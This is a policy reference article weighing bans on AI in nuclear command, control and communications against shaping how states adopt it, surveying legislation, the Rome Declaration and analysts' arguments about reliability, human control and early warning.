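# Banning AI in Nuclear Command Systems or Shaping How It Is Adopted

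## Nuclear command systems, AI and the two kinds of policy

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders, and transmit and carry out their orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nearly all of them are modernizing their arsenals, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States is also rebuilding its NC3, whose architecture dates from the Cold War, and must decide what artificial intelligence should do in it.

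Governments and analysts have two kinds of policy to choose from, bans and shaping. A ban forbids a defined use of AI outright. A moratorium is a ban that lasts for a limited time or until a stated condition holds. Shaping influences which AI uses a state adopts, in what order and with what safeguards, without forbidding AI as such. Whether the two policies conflict depends on what the ban covers, and judging that requires knowing what happens between the first sign of an incoming missile and a retaliatory launch.

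### From detection to launch

The American command chain is the example here because much more about it is public. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) names two principles behind it. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use (positive control), and they must never work without that order (negative control). A change that improves one can weaken the other, so engineers are wary of even small changes to NC3.

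The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which records a workshop for 30 officials, academics and other specialists, distinguishes three kinds of software in nuclear command systems. Rule-based software applies criteria that programmers wrote. Machine learning finds its own criteria in training data, so its developers can measure how often it is right but cannot always explain why. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces new text or images.

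The chain starts with sensors. Infrared satellites watch for the heat of a missile's exhaust and would probably give the first indication of an attack. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom cover the shortest flight paths over the pole. American procedure requires corroboration from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Computers have done the first sorting of sensor data since the 1950s. The SAGE air-defence network processed radar data, later early-warning radars filtered cluttered returns, and by the 1970s satellites could pick out missile plumes automatically. Machine learning would be used at this same sorting stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to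 judge whether it is likely to be a missile.

People then have to decide whether the signals amount to an attack. In the United States, they do this through a series of escalating conferences over secure lines. The early ones assess the warning data, and a missile attack conference follows if the evidence of an attack grows stronger. AI could help by comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, spotting a sensor whose readings suggest a malfunction, or merging radar, satellite and intelligence reports into one picture.

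Advice to the leader overlaps with this assessment. The missile attack conference links the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. STRATCOM's staff keep a library of pre-planned strikes and can adapt them to the crisis. Hays suggests that AI could model how an adversary might respond to each move and point out options that planners had missed. If language models belong anywhere in the chain, it is at this stage, where the product is a briefing. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) describes a more modest aim from General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, who said in November 2024 that he would rather tell a president to wait a couple of minutes for options than a couple of hours.

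The president alone makes the decision. He proves his identity with codes on a card that he keeps on or near his person, and he picks from the options. AI could enter this step only by replacing him. Neither side proposed that in a January 2025 debate in Washington on whether AI should have any part in nuclear command, which was covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*.

Once the president has decided, the Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code. They send it by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. At the officers' panel that TWZ attended in 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI should pick the fastest and most secure path for such a message, because a human operator could not tell which of many channels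 an enemy had compromised.

Crews in silos, submarines and bombers carry out the order. They check the message against sealed codes, and no one can complete the procedure alone. Electronic locks called permissive action links keep most US weapons from arming without a further code. AI might detect anomalies in these checks. But Hays points out that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process down, and software tuned for speed works against that purpose.

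How long may all this take? Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. He gives totals and no timetable by step, but the steps draw on one budget. Launch on warning is a posture that lets a state retaliate after it detects an attack and before the warheads land. Under that posture the land-based missiles have to leave their silos before the attack reaches them, so the leader gets whatever the other steps leave over:

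time to decide = flight time − (detection + assessment + advice) − (transmission + execution)

If, for illustration, everything before the decision takes eight minutes and everything after it takes five, a 30-minute flight leaves 17 minutes to decide and a 15-minute flight leaves two. Halving the flight time cuts the time for judgement by almost nine tenths because the other steps still take just as long. AI is appealing for warning and assessment because each minute it saves there could give the president another minute to decide. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, made this argument in the January 2025 debate. A state prepared to absorb the attack and retaliate later does not face this time limit, provided that enough of its weapons and command links survive.

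Su and colleagues note that the US departments of Defense and State tend to use "launch under attack" for what others call launch on warning. Hays uses the term only for waiting to launch until the first detonation. The US government does not say which of the two it would do.

Other countries can have far less time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the May 2025 conflict with India, his country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues cite this figure, which covers only the assessment step and comes from an interested party. If it is even roughly right, that would not be enough time to hold a conference like the American one.

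### How much AI is in NC3 now

Nuclear command systems, at least in the United States, use less AI than the public debate might suggest, and most of that AI is old. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2025 workshop reported that the country uses rule-based AI at several points, for example to fuse data from multiple command centres for early warning. They thought it likely that the military was exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI. Much of the equipment is too old to run modern AI. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems used floppy disks until 2019, according to Breaking Defense, and staff in military operations centres sometimes still type in data by hand or relay it over secure phones.

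Officers have said publicly how they want to use AI. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that STRATCOM would use it to speed up human decision-making, and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. On the 2025 panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force spoke of using AI to predict maintenance needs and track cyber threats. These statements describe intentions and show little about what anyone has installed. In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had still made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

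The evidence since then is mixed. In March 2026 STRATCOM invited companies and universities to join an NC3 Innovation Alliance, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. In August its new commander, Admiral Richard Correll, listed NC3 modernization and AI integration among the Pentagon's simultaneous tasks, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, but this does not establish that the AI is going into NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026), analysts who also wrote on the subject in 2024, judged in June 2026 that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They add that work on NC3 cybersecurity continues.

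In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI that fuses radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into a running picture of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) requires data to be displayed within five seconds of arrival, with a goal of two. The alerts are to support work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or no human step. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project in missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The project is not labelled as NC3, but American early-warning radars and infrared satellites serve both missile defence and nuclear warning. If such software works well in missile defence, its output could reach the nuclear command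 chain without anyone having decided to put AI into NC3.

Outsiders know very little about Russia and China, so any claim that either is ahead or behind in nuclear AI rests on thin evidence. Su and colleagues describe China as building a layered warning network of satellites and several types of radar, but say nobody has yet directly linked AI to it. In China, the term NC3 refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. Russia had taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear command when Su and colleagues wrote, though Western studies find broad agreement among Russian experts that people should stay central. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet retaliation system that former White House official Pranay Vaddi cites in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as proof that the issue is old.

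### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role in such systems in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop it. Su and colleagues stress that states have not agreed on these definitions or on what "human control" requires. TWZ, for instance, sums up the American officers' position as "in or at least on the loop", which combines two quite different arrangements. No one can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so a person on the loop could stop it only in the seconds before launch.

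The terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a human's role in a single action, not the whole chain. A president may be in the loop for the launch order while software earlier in the chain discards radar tracks that no operator ever sees. Humans are out of the loop for that filtering step, even though the president decides whether to launch.

A person's presence also does not guarantee that the person exercises judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop pointed to a considerable literature on people who follow machine instructions despite obvious reasons not to. Scharre, who argued against nuclear AI in the January 2025 debate, worried most about a warning system that is accurate throughout peacetime. Operators would stop checking it because of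 its good record, and in a real crisis it would then face conditions absent from its training data.

### Four things a ban could forbid

Someone who favours "a ban on AI in nuclear command" may mean any of four rules, which differ greatly in what states would have to give up.

| Scope of the ban | What it would stop | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machine launch | Use of a nuclear weapon without a human decision at the time of use | AI in warning, planning, communications and maintenance |
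| AI in decision support | AI that gathers, filters, assesses or presents information and options to the people who decide | Message routing, cyber defence, maintenance |
| AI anywhere in NC3 | Machine launch, decision support, routing, cyber defence and maintenance of NC3 equipment | AI in conventional forces, including shared sensors unless the text covers them |
| Uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed drones and underwater craft without a crew | AI in the chain itself, crewed bombers and submarines, missiles |

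A ban on machine launch would not take away anything that American officers say they have or want, and several nuclear-armed states have already endorsed human control over nuclear use in political statements. This makes the ban the easiest of the four rules to accept, but it also means that the ban alone would not change any current American project.

A ban on AI in decision support would constrain states immediately, and its drafters would first have to define AI. The workshop used a US commission's definition of AI as the ability of a computer to do what has "traditionally required human intelligence". Read literally, that covers the automatic filtering of radar returns, which has been in use since the Cold War and which Hays considers too hard for human operators to do unaided. A ban using that definition would require states to dismantle their existing warning systems. The drafters would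 therefore have to name a specific technology, such as machine learning or generative AI, and update the ban as that technology changed.

Extending the ban to all of NC3 would also cover uses that few people worry about. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that AI for maintenance and force management carries little risk and might make the weapons safer. A ban this broad would also have to define where NC3 ends, which is hard because NC3 shares satellites, radars and communications links with conventional forces. According to Hays, the military's nuclear-certified communications satellites carry conventional traffic most of the time.

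A ban on uncrewed vehicles concerns the carrier of the weapon. The usual example is Poseidon, a long-range torpedo that Russia has been developing to carry a nuclear warhead. A bomber crew can decide to turn back, but a craft that patrols without a crew depends on its software and radio link, and its designers must decide in advance what it does if the link fails. Ballistic missiles also fly without a crew, so the ban would have to distinguish craft that a state sends out before deciding to use nuclear weapons from missiles that it launches afterwards. Neither this ban nor a ban on machine launch implies the other, because a person could keep full control of a nuclear-armed drone, and a computer could in principle fire a missile from an ordinary silo.

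### The levers of shaping

Those who want to shape how AI is adopted have more tools than those who want to ban it, but the tools are more loosely related. Some work through a state's own procurement and others through its rivals.

- Order of adoption. A state can start with maintenance, training and simulation, where people have time to check the output, and leave decision support until last or leave it out. The workshop's participants rated planning, targeting and decision support as the riskiest uses.
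- Test standards. At the time of the workshop the participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3. They wanted such metrics, and they wanted each proposal to compete against alternatives without AI. Certification exists for older systems, but Hays warns that the military is deploying new satellite networks faster than anyone can settle how to certify them.
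- Design rules. Engineers can keep the requirement for independent sensors, separate AI components from the most sensitive ones, make a system show its reasons and its confidence, and preserve deliberate delays.
- Force posture. If the aim is more time for the leader, a state can also get it by relying less on launch on warning. No AI is necessary for that.
- Dialogue. Rivals can agree on terms and exchange information, which may stop each from assuming that the other has automated its launch decision.
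- Supplier terms. A government can write safeguards into its contracts. DIU's call asks vendors for transparent reasoning, confidence scores, a record of where the data came from, and documentation that lets officials evaluate the models and their training data. An AI company could set conditions from its side too, on what a military customer may do with its model.

Nothing on this list conflicts with a ban on machine launch. The Federation of American Scientists recommends both putting launch authority off limits to AI and setting metrics, training and comparative tests for other uses. A state could sign a treaty against machine launch and also issue test standards for its early-warning software.

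Much of the dispute is therefore about scope and priorities. People who think states might hand the launch decision to a machine want the prohibition first. Others think that no state would do so and that the danger lies in the information reaching the leader. They see the prohibition as harmless but somewhat irrelevant, and worry that it uses up diplomatic attention. The two policies conflict only over the wider bans. If a state bans machine learning in decision support, it has no use for a standard for testing it there, since issuing such a standard means accepting that some systems will pass.

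## The case for a ban

Most people who call for a ban on AI in nuclear command want to forbid machines from launching nuclear weapons, not to remove AI from all of NC3. Some would also forbid AI from choosing targets, and a few proposals go much further. The scope matters because a strong argument against machine launch may be a weak one against AI in a radar.

### What the proposals would forbid

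The best-known proposal for a ban is the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, which Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues introduced in April 2023. A House version had 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics's page on the act.

The Senate text would bar federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". This means that a person controls the selection and engagement of targets, and the time, location and manner of use. The text uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, which is one that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once activated.

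The operative clause does not contain the term AI. It would cover a rule-based computer that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, but not a language model that drafts strike options for a president. It also restricts only the use of such a system, so the Pentagon could still pay to develop one. Markey described his aim more broadly. The news site Common Dreams quoted him as wanting humans alone to "command, control, and launch nuclear weapons".

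Congress did not pass the bill, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. Fox News reported that Markey also offered an amendment with the same purpose. In 2026, lawmakers proposed the idea again in bills with other names.

In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate, which would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The word "execution" could cover more than a machine's decision to launch. Air Force officers want software that picks the safest path for an Emergency Action Message, and the ban could cover that too, because the software helps carry out a launch that a president has ordered. The summary from Senator Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), suggests the narrower purpose of leaving the decision solely with the commander in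 chief.

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, followed in June. It would forbid using AI to execute a nuclear launch or select nuclear targets. Her office called this "an absolute prohibition" in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Another section of the bill, however, lists the same two uses among "high-consequence" applications that a senior official may approve after testing and legal review, although an absolute prohibition would leave nothing to approve. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, objected in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* that an undersecretary could sign off on AI in nuclear command. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that approval cannot override the prohibition would resolve the conflict.

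Another 2026 bill, the HALO Act, would write into law the Pentagon's existing policy against removing humans from decisions on nuclear use, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A Senate committee also included a ban on AI launch decisions, but not on AI targeting, in its draft defence authorization act, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

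The widest official proposal came from a British House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which recommended in December 2023 that the government lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Read literally, that covers message routing and maintenance as well as launch. The government replied in February 2024 by restating that people would keep political control of British nuclear weapons at all times. This would have been a good answer to a call for a ban on machine launch, but the committee had recommended a much broader ban.

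Alice Saltini, then a researcher at the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, had proposed a moratorium a few months earlier. In a July 2023 article, she urged nuclear-armed states to hold off integrating AI into nuclear decision-making and suggested starting at that summer's preparatory meeting of the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Her proposal covers roughly what this reference calls decision support. A moratorium is easier for a government to accept than a permanent ban because it leaves open the possibility that AI will one day be good enough. But someone has to set the condition for ending it, and if that condition is proof of reliability in a real attack, the moratorium may never end.

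Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wants "enforceable and clear prohibitions". In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) says that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but "clearly insufficient". He asks nuclear-armed states to commit, through coordinated action or a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also asks them to build "firebreaks" into their command systems, which are barriers that stop a chain of automated actions from leading to nuclear use unless a person approves.

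Kimball's main example of a firebreak is physical separation. Software that helps to detect an attack would have no connection to launch authority, so a false alarm could lead to a launch only if a person acted on it. Separation would not keep a president from believing a false alarm, however. Kimball would also keep AI out of selecting targets for war plans and out of "adaptive" targeting, in which software revises the targets during a conflict. This targeting rule would affect current American hopes for AI more than separation would, because STRATCOM's commanders want AI to produce options faster. In a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball proposed technical talks on firebreaks, regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use, and independent audits.

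Kimball gave his July speech at a Vatican-hosted assembly of Nobel laureates and other specialists. The more than 200 participants included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). They adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), which became known as the Rome Declaration. In it, they declared that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. They also called for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own nuclear forces for weaknesses that could lead to unauthorized use.

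A treaty against "reckless" integration would need tests for recklessness, because every government will regard its own integration as careful. Those tests would make the treaty look a lot like a set of adoption standards. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" and wanted governments to turn its principles into rules.

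### Five arguments for prohibition

These proposals draw on five arguments, which are separate enough that a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | One wrongful launch is intolerable. Only data from real attacks could show that an AI system is reliable enough, and such data barely exist. | States should keep AI out of decisions that could lead to a launch. |
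| Clarity | Officials can stretch a standard of degree. A flat prohibition leaves them less to stretch, and others can recognize a breach more easily. | The rule should be flat. |
| Timing | Once a military relies on a system, its users and suppliers defend it. Nuclear commands do not yet rely heavily on modern AI. | States should agree on the rule now. |
| Stigma and participation | Governments care whether others regard a practice as illegitimate. States without nuclear weapons have no say in how nuclear-armed states equip themselves, but they can help to write a treaty. | A treaty gives outsiders influence that technical standards do not. |
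| Durability | A new government can change a policy by itself, but it cannot repeal a law by itself. | Human control belongs in law. |

Paul Scharre made the reliability argument in the January 2025 debate that Breaking Defense covered. "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" he asked, and answered that thankfully there is none. Self-driving cars still cause fatal crashes, even though their developers have abundant data from real roads. Scharre accepted that such an error rate may be tolerable on a road, or even in a conventional airstrike, but thought it far too high for nuclear command.

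A little statistics shows how demanding his standard is. Suppose a system passes *n* independent and realistic tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

so the tests support, with 95 percent confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, engineers would need about three million realistic tests. They can simulate attacks in any number. But a simulation counts as realistic only if it resembles a real attack, and nobody has a real one to compare it with.

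The argument is strong against AI that assesses attacks or advises leaders, but weaker against AI that filters sensor returns. Satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so engineers have data on whether a hot plume belongs to a missile. They have no data on whether ambiguous signals during a crisis amount to a nuclear attack, or on how an adversary would respond to a particular strike.

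Officers and presidents have no experience of nuclear war either. Scharre replied in early 2025 that humans can respond flexibly to new conditions and AI cannot, though better models may since have weakened the claim about AI. The shortage of test data remains however well a model performs elsewhere. Kimball grants that the few people who can order a launch may behave irrationally, but he sees this as a reason not to add the danger of computer errors. The reliability argument also depends on a premise its proponents seldom state: that a system would make fewer dangerous mistakes without AI than with it. Almost everyone accepts this premise for launch authority, but it is an open question for early warning.

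One argument for a ban is that it is clear. The summary from Senator Slotkin's office states that militaries must set out which decisions stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Under such a rule, a better model is no reason to reopen the question, and nobody has to argue with a contractor about test scores. Slotkin's bill is less definite about conventional autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" and lets the secretary of defense waive the requirement for a year at a time. González told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined could make the law meaningless. The bill's nuclear clause has no such qualifier, and the waiver does not apply to it.

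But only the narrow ban is clear. A legislator can write a one-sentence ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons. A ban on AI in decision support needs so many definitions and exceptions that it would require judgements of degree, as "reckless" already does in the Rome Declaration and "meaningful" does in Markey's bill. Inspection is a separate problem, even for a flat rule, because outsiders may not be able to see a breach inside classified software.

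The participants in the Rome assembly compared the present to the 1940s. When nuclear weapons were new, they wrote, the world had a chance to avoid a permanent state of fear, and "we failed". They want governments to act on AI "while the choice remains ours". *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025), a submission for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), illustrates the interests that could grow around military AI. It reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet received about $28 billion from the military budgets of the US and other governments between 2018 and 2022. That sum covers military work of every kind, so it shows how strong the suppliers are in general but isn't evidence of a lobby for nuclear AI.

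The early period may already be ending. Kimball quotes Admiral Correll, STRATCOM's commander, who told a House committee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Correll was referring to the analysis of large streams of data, which a headquarters can do without putting AI into warning or launch equipment. Still, a broad ban would now take away tools his staff already use.

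Supporters of a ban tend to overlook a drawback of acting early. Rule-makers know least about which uses will prove dangerous before deployment, so they may forbid a harmless use or miss the most dangerous one. Saltini's moratorium handles this problem better than a permanent ban because it allows time to learn without committing anyone to the first version of the rule.

The argument from stigma has the least direct evidence. The Rome participants want to strengthen the norms in the NPT and in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that outlaws the weapons entirely. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. Kimball reports that at the 2026 NPT review conference the five nuclear-armed members forced out every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations. Outsiders who could not get those states to promise negotiations in a conference document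 will find it hard to shame them into giving up a warning system they value.

Machine launch is a more promising target for stigma because governments already disown it. A treaty would add little shame, but it could make it more embarrassing for a government to change its mind later. Giving other states a say is easier to defend than relying on stigma. A nuclear war would spread beyond the states that fought it, so other states have a claim to be heard whether or not their disapproval has any effect. Building on General Assembly resolution 80/23, Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a representative group of governmental experts.

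The argument with the most recent evidence is that a ban would be more durable than a policy. The Pentagon already had a policy of keeping a human in the loop when Markey and his House allies introduced their bill. In a press release that Framingham Source republished, they presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy". Kimball likewise finds "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate. He points out that a 2023 American declaration on military AI originally asked states to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but that the published version no longer contains the passage.

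Policy on other military AI has since changed quickly. Liang reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomy in weapons. Markey's bill would have kept a later rewrite from altering the law by adopting the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as it stood on the day of enactment. The "any lawful use" policy also makes statutes more important, because if a contract permits whatever is lawful, only a law can prohibit a use.

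On nuclear weapons specifically, stated US policy has not changed. Kimball notes that the US report to the 2026 NPT conference still promised a human in the loop "in all cases". A ban would insure against a change in that policy, but only to a degree. A later Congress could repeal it, and Michael Klare, also of the Arms Control Association, told Responsible Statecraft that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, published in War on the Rocks, adds that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements on a disobedient executive and must rely on funding, oversight and impeachment. That favours Markey's choice of a spending ban over a simple prohibition. A US law would also not bind Russia, China or any other foreign government, each of which would need a law of its own or a treaty.

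### Banning all military AI, or all nuclear weapons

Some campaigners think a rule about nuclear command is too narrow. Acheson urges states to stop using AI for any military purpose and to pursue a global prohibition. Acheson's moral reason is that software has no compassion, does not understand the value of a life, and will not hesitate over an order as a soldier might. The political reason is that governance is "insufficient in the face of the profits and power" that developers seek, so safeguards will fail.

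A ban this wide does not require anyone to say where NC3 ends. It would also cover a danger outside NC3. Kimball warns that AI could help a state find and track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival might then fear for its ability to retaliate, and build more weapons or strike first in a crisis. A ban on AI in the rival's command system would not address that danger. The difficulty with Acheson's proposal is that it would require armed forces to give up a technology they already use in wars, and it offers them no partial step to take first.

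Others see the weapons themselves as the problem. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War helped initiate the Rome assembly, and Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) presented its outcome as a call for the complete elimination of nuclear arms, with AI as an added risk. The declaration supports this reading, since its participants ask for negotiations, within an agreed and time-bound framework, on the "verifiable and irreversible elimination" of the weapons. The reasoning is that people came close to nuclear disaster long before machine learning, and that a human could still launch the weapons even if humans kept perfect control over them.

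Abolishing nuclear weapons would prevent accidental launches, but it leaves open what to do about AI over the next ten years, because the weapons will still exist while negotiations go on. The Rome participants seem to accept this, since they also ask for lower alert levels, longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning. Those steps would reduce the danger of a false alarm, whether it came from a person, an old computer or a new one.

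### What supporters of a ban would still allow

Most of these advocates, though not Acheson, would leave a good deal of military AI in place. Slotkin's bill states that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces, and her office gives military strength as the reason. Gillibrand's bill would let AI support analysis, prioritization, recommendations and other decision-support functions, provided it does not replace accountable human judgement. It also protects the use of AI to defend weapons systems and military networks against cyberattack. Gillibrand says she does not want to stifle technological progress, and the exception for cyber defence also fits her aim of preserving human control, since an intruder in a command network threatens that control too.

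Kimball concedes less, but he does not ask states to remove AI from early warning. He assumes that algorithms will assist there, and his firebreak would cut their connection to launch authority. He also demands regular reports on AI tools in nuclear operations, which implies that some tools will remain. Scharre was stricter in the 2025 debate, where he opposed even a limited role for AI in nuclear command.

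These concessions make a ban easier to pass but leave a hard case unsettled. Suppose software ranks ten possible nuclear targets and a general accepts the top three without changes. Gillibrand's bill permits AI to make recommendations but forbids the Pentagon to use AI to select nuclear targets. Either the general or the software could fairly be said to have selected these targets, so it is unclear whether the bill would forbid this use.

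## The case for shaping how AI is adopted

A general who accepts a computer's top three targets without changes would comply with any ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons. People who favour shaping how AI is adopted see this as the typical danger, because the general makes the decision but software has largely determined it. They want to govern that software, and they doubt that prohibition is the way to do it.

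Christian Ruhl made an early version of this case in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022), a report for Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors. The report covers military AI in general, and nuclear early warning and decision support are only part of it. In the executive summary, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, he describes a treaty banning autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", as the most widely advocated solution but "not the most tractable". These donors call a problem tractable if more money and work would make real progress on it. Ruhl's claim is therefore about what additional donations can achieve, and he could still welcome a treaty if states signed one.

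Ruhl advised donors to concentrate on strategic risks, meaning effects on nuclear stability and on the chance of war between great powers, because the largest campaigning organisations already work on humanitarian harm. He also advised them to start with the states most likely to build and use the systems, perhaps in bilateral talks, before seeking agreement among all states. He concluded that donors should pay for research on strategic risks and for confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, which reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces.

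Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, applied similar reasoning to nuclear command itself. He listed keeping AI out of it entirely among "unsatisfactory solutions", though he granted that doing so would greatly reduce the risk of machine learning causing a launch by mistake. His main objection was that it would not happen, since the United States was very likely pursuing some integration already. He also thought abstaining would mean giving up possible benefits, because AI might improve early warning, keep communications working in a crisis, and defend nuclear systems against cyberattacks that use AI. A state can be less aggressive if it trusts its weapons to survive an attack, and it might invite coercion if it abstained while its rivals did not.

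Rautenbach thought a ban was unlikely but still worth arguing for, like the elimination of missile silos. His advice was for grantmakers who want the most impact per dollar. He listed "improve AI" alongside a ban as an unsatisfactory solution because he did not expect engineers to fix the technology, since some accidents are inevitable in complex systems.

### Why a ban may be the wrong aim

Ruhl, Rautenbach and later writers rely on several arguments, and they do not all apply to the same ban.

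A narrow ban would forbid letting a computer decide on a nuclear launch, which no state is known to plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, finds no serious proposal to do this. He worries more about systems that a narrow ban would permit. He imagines one in which machines handle every step from the first sensor reading to a high-confidence recommendation on the leader's desk. The leader still decides, so the state keeps its promise of a human in the loop, but the leader has only the information the machine provided. The argument depends on a prediction about what states will want, and Rautenbach himself allowed that a state with doubts about the survival of its arsenal might find full automation worth the risk.

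A broad ban would give up gains in safety. Rautenbach cites research suggesting that machine learning could tell objects apart on radar better than existing methods, which might mean fewer false alarms. Lin suggests using AI to help screen and identify staff. The US military continuously evaluates everyone with access to nuclear weapons for signs of trouble such as debts, drug use or criminal conduct. AI could flag records for a person to review, and it could help recognise authorised staff at a door by the way they walk. These uses would strengthen human control over the weapons, and a ban on AI throughout the nuclear enterprise would forbid them. But both authors describe what AI could do, and neither has results from a warning system in service, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

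The states that matter most may refuse to join. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, give some evidence of this. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 summit's text, only the United States endorsed the 2024 text, and neither endorsed the 2026 text. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reported that 35 of the 85 countries present in 2026 signed. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the text China declined in 2024 included the principle that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. Two months after that summit, President Xi Jinping affirmed much the same principle in a meeting with President Biden. This sequence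 seems to support Ruhl's advice to begin with the key states.

The same record is also a problem for shaping. The principles in the 2026 text called for risk assessments, robust testing and proper training of operators. These are shaping measures, and the two largest military powers would not endorse them either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* raises the question of whether middle powers will advance such rules and confidence-building measures if the great powers stay out.

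AI is also hard to separate from other software. Lin calls machine learning just another way of programming a computer, so it could be used wherever the nuclear enterprise has a computer. Staff who write reports with predictive text are already using AI in nuclear command, and nobody objects. Rautenbach cites an estimate that 39 percent of NC3 subsystems could take machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of NC3 components at more than 200, which would make roughly 80 places where inspectors and lawyers could dispute what a ban covers. This is a good argument against banning AI throughout NC3 but a poor one against banning machine launch, which needs a boundary at only one point in the chain.

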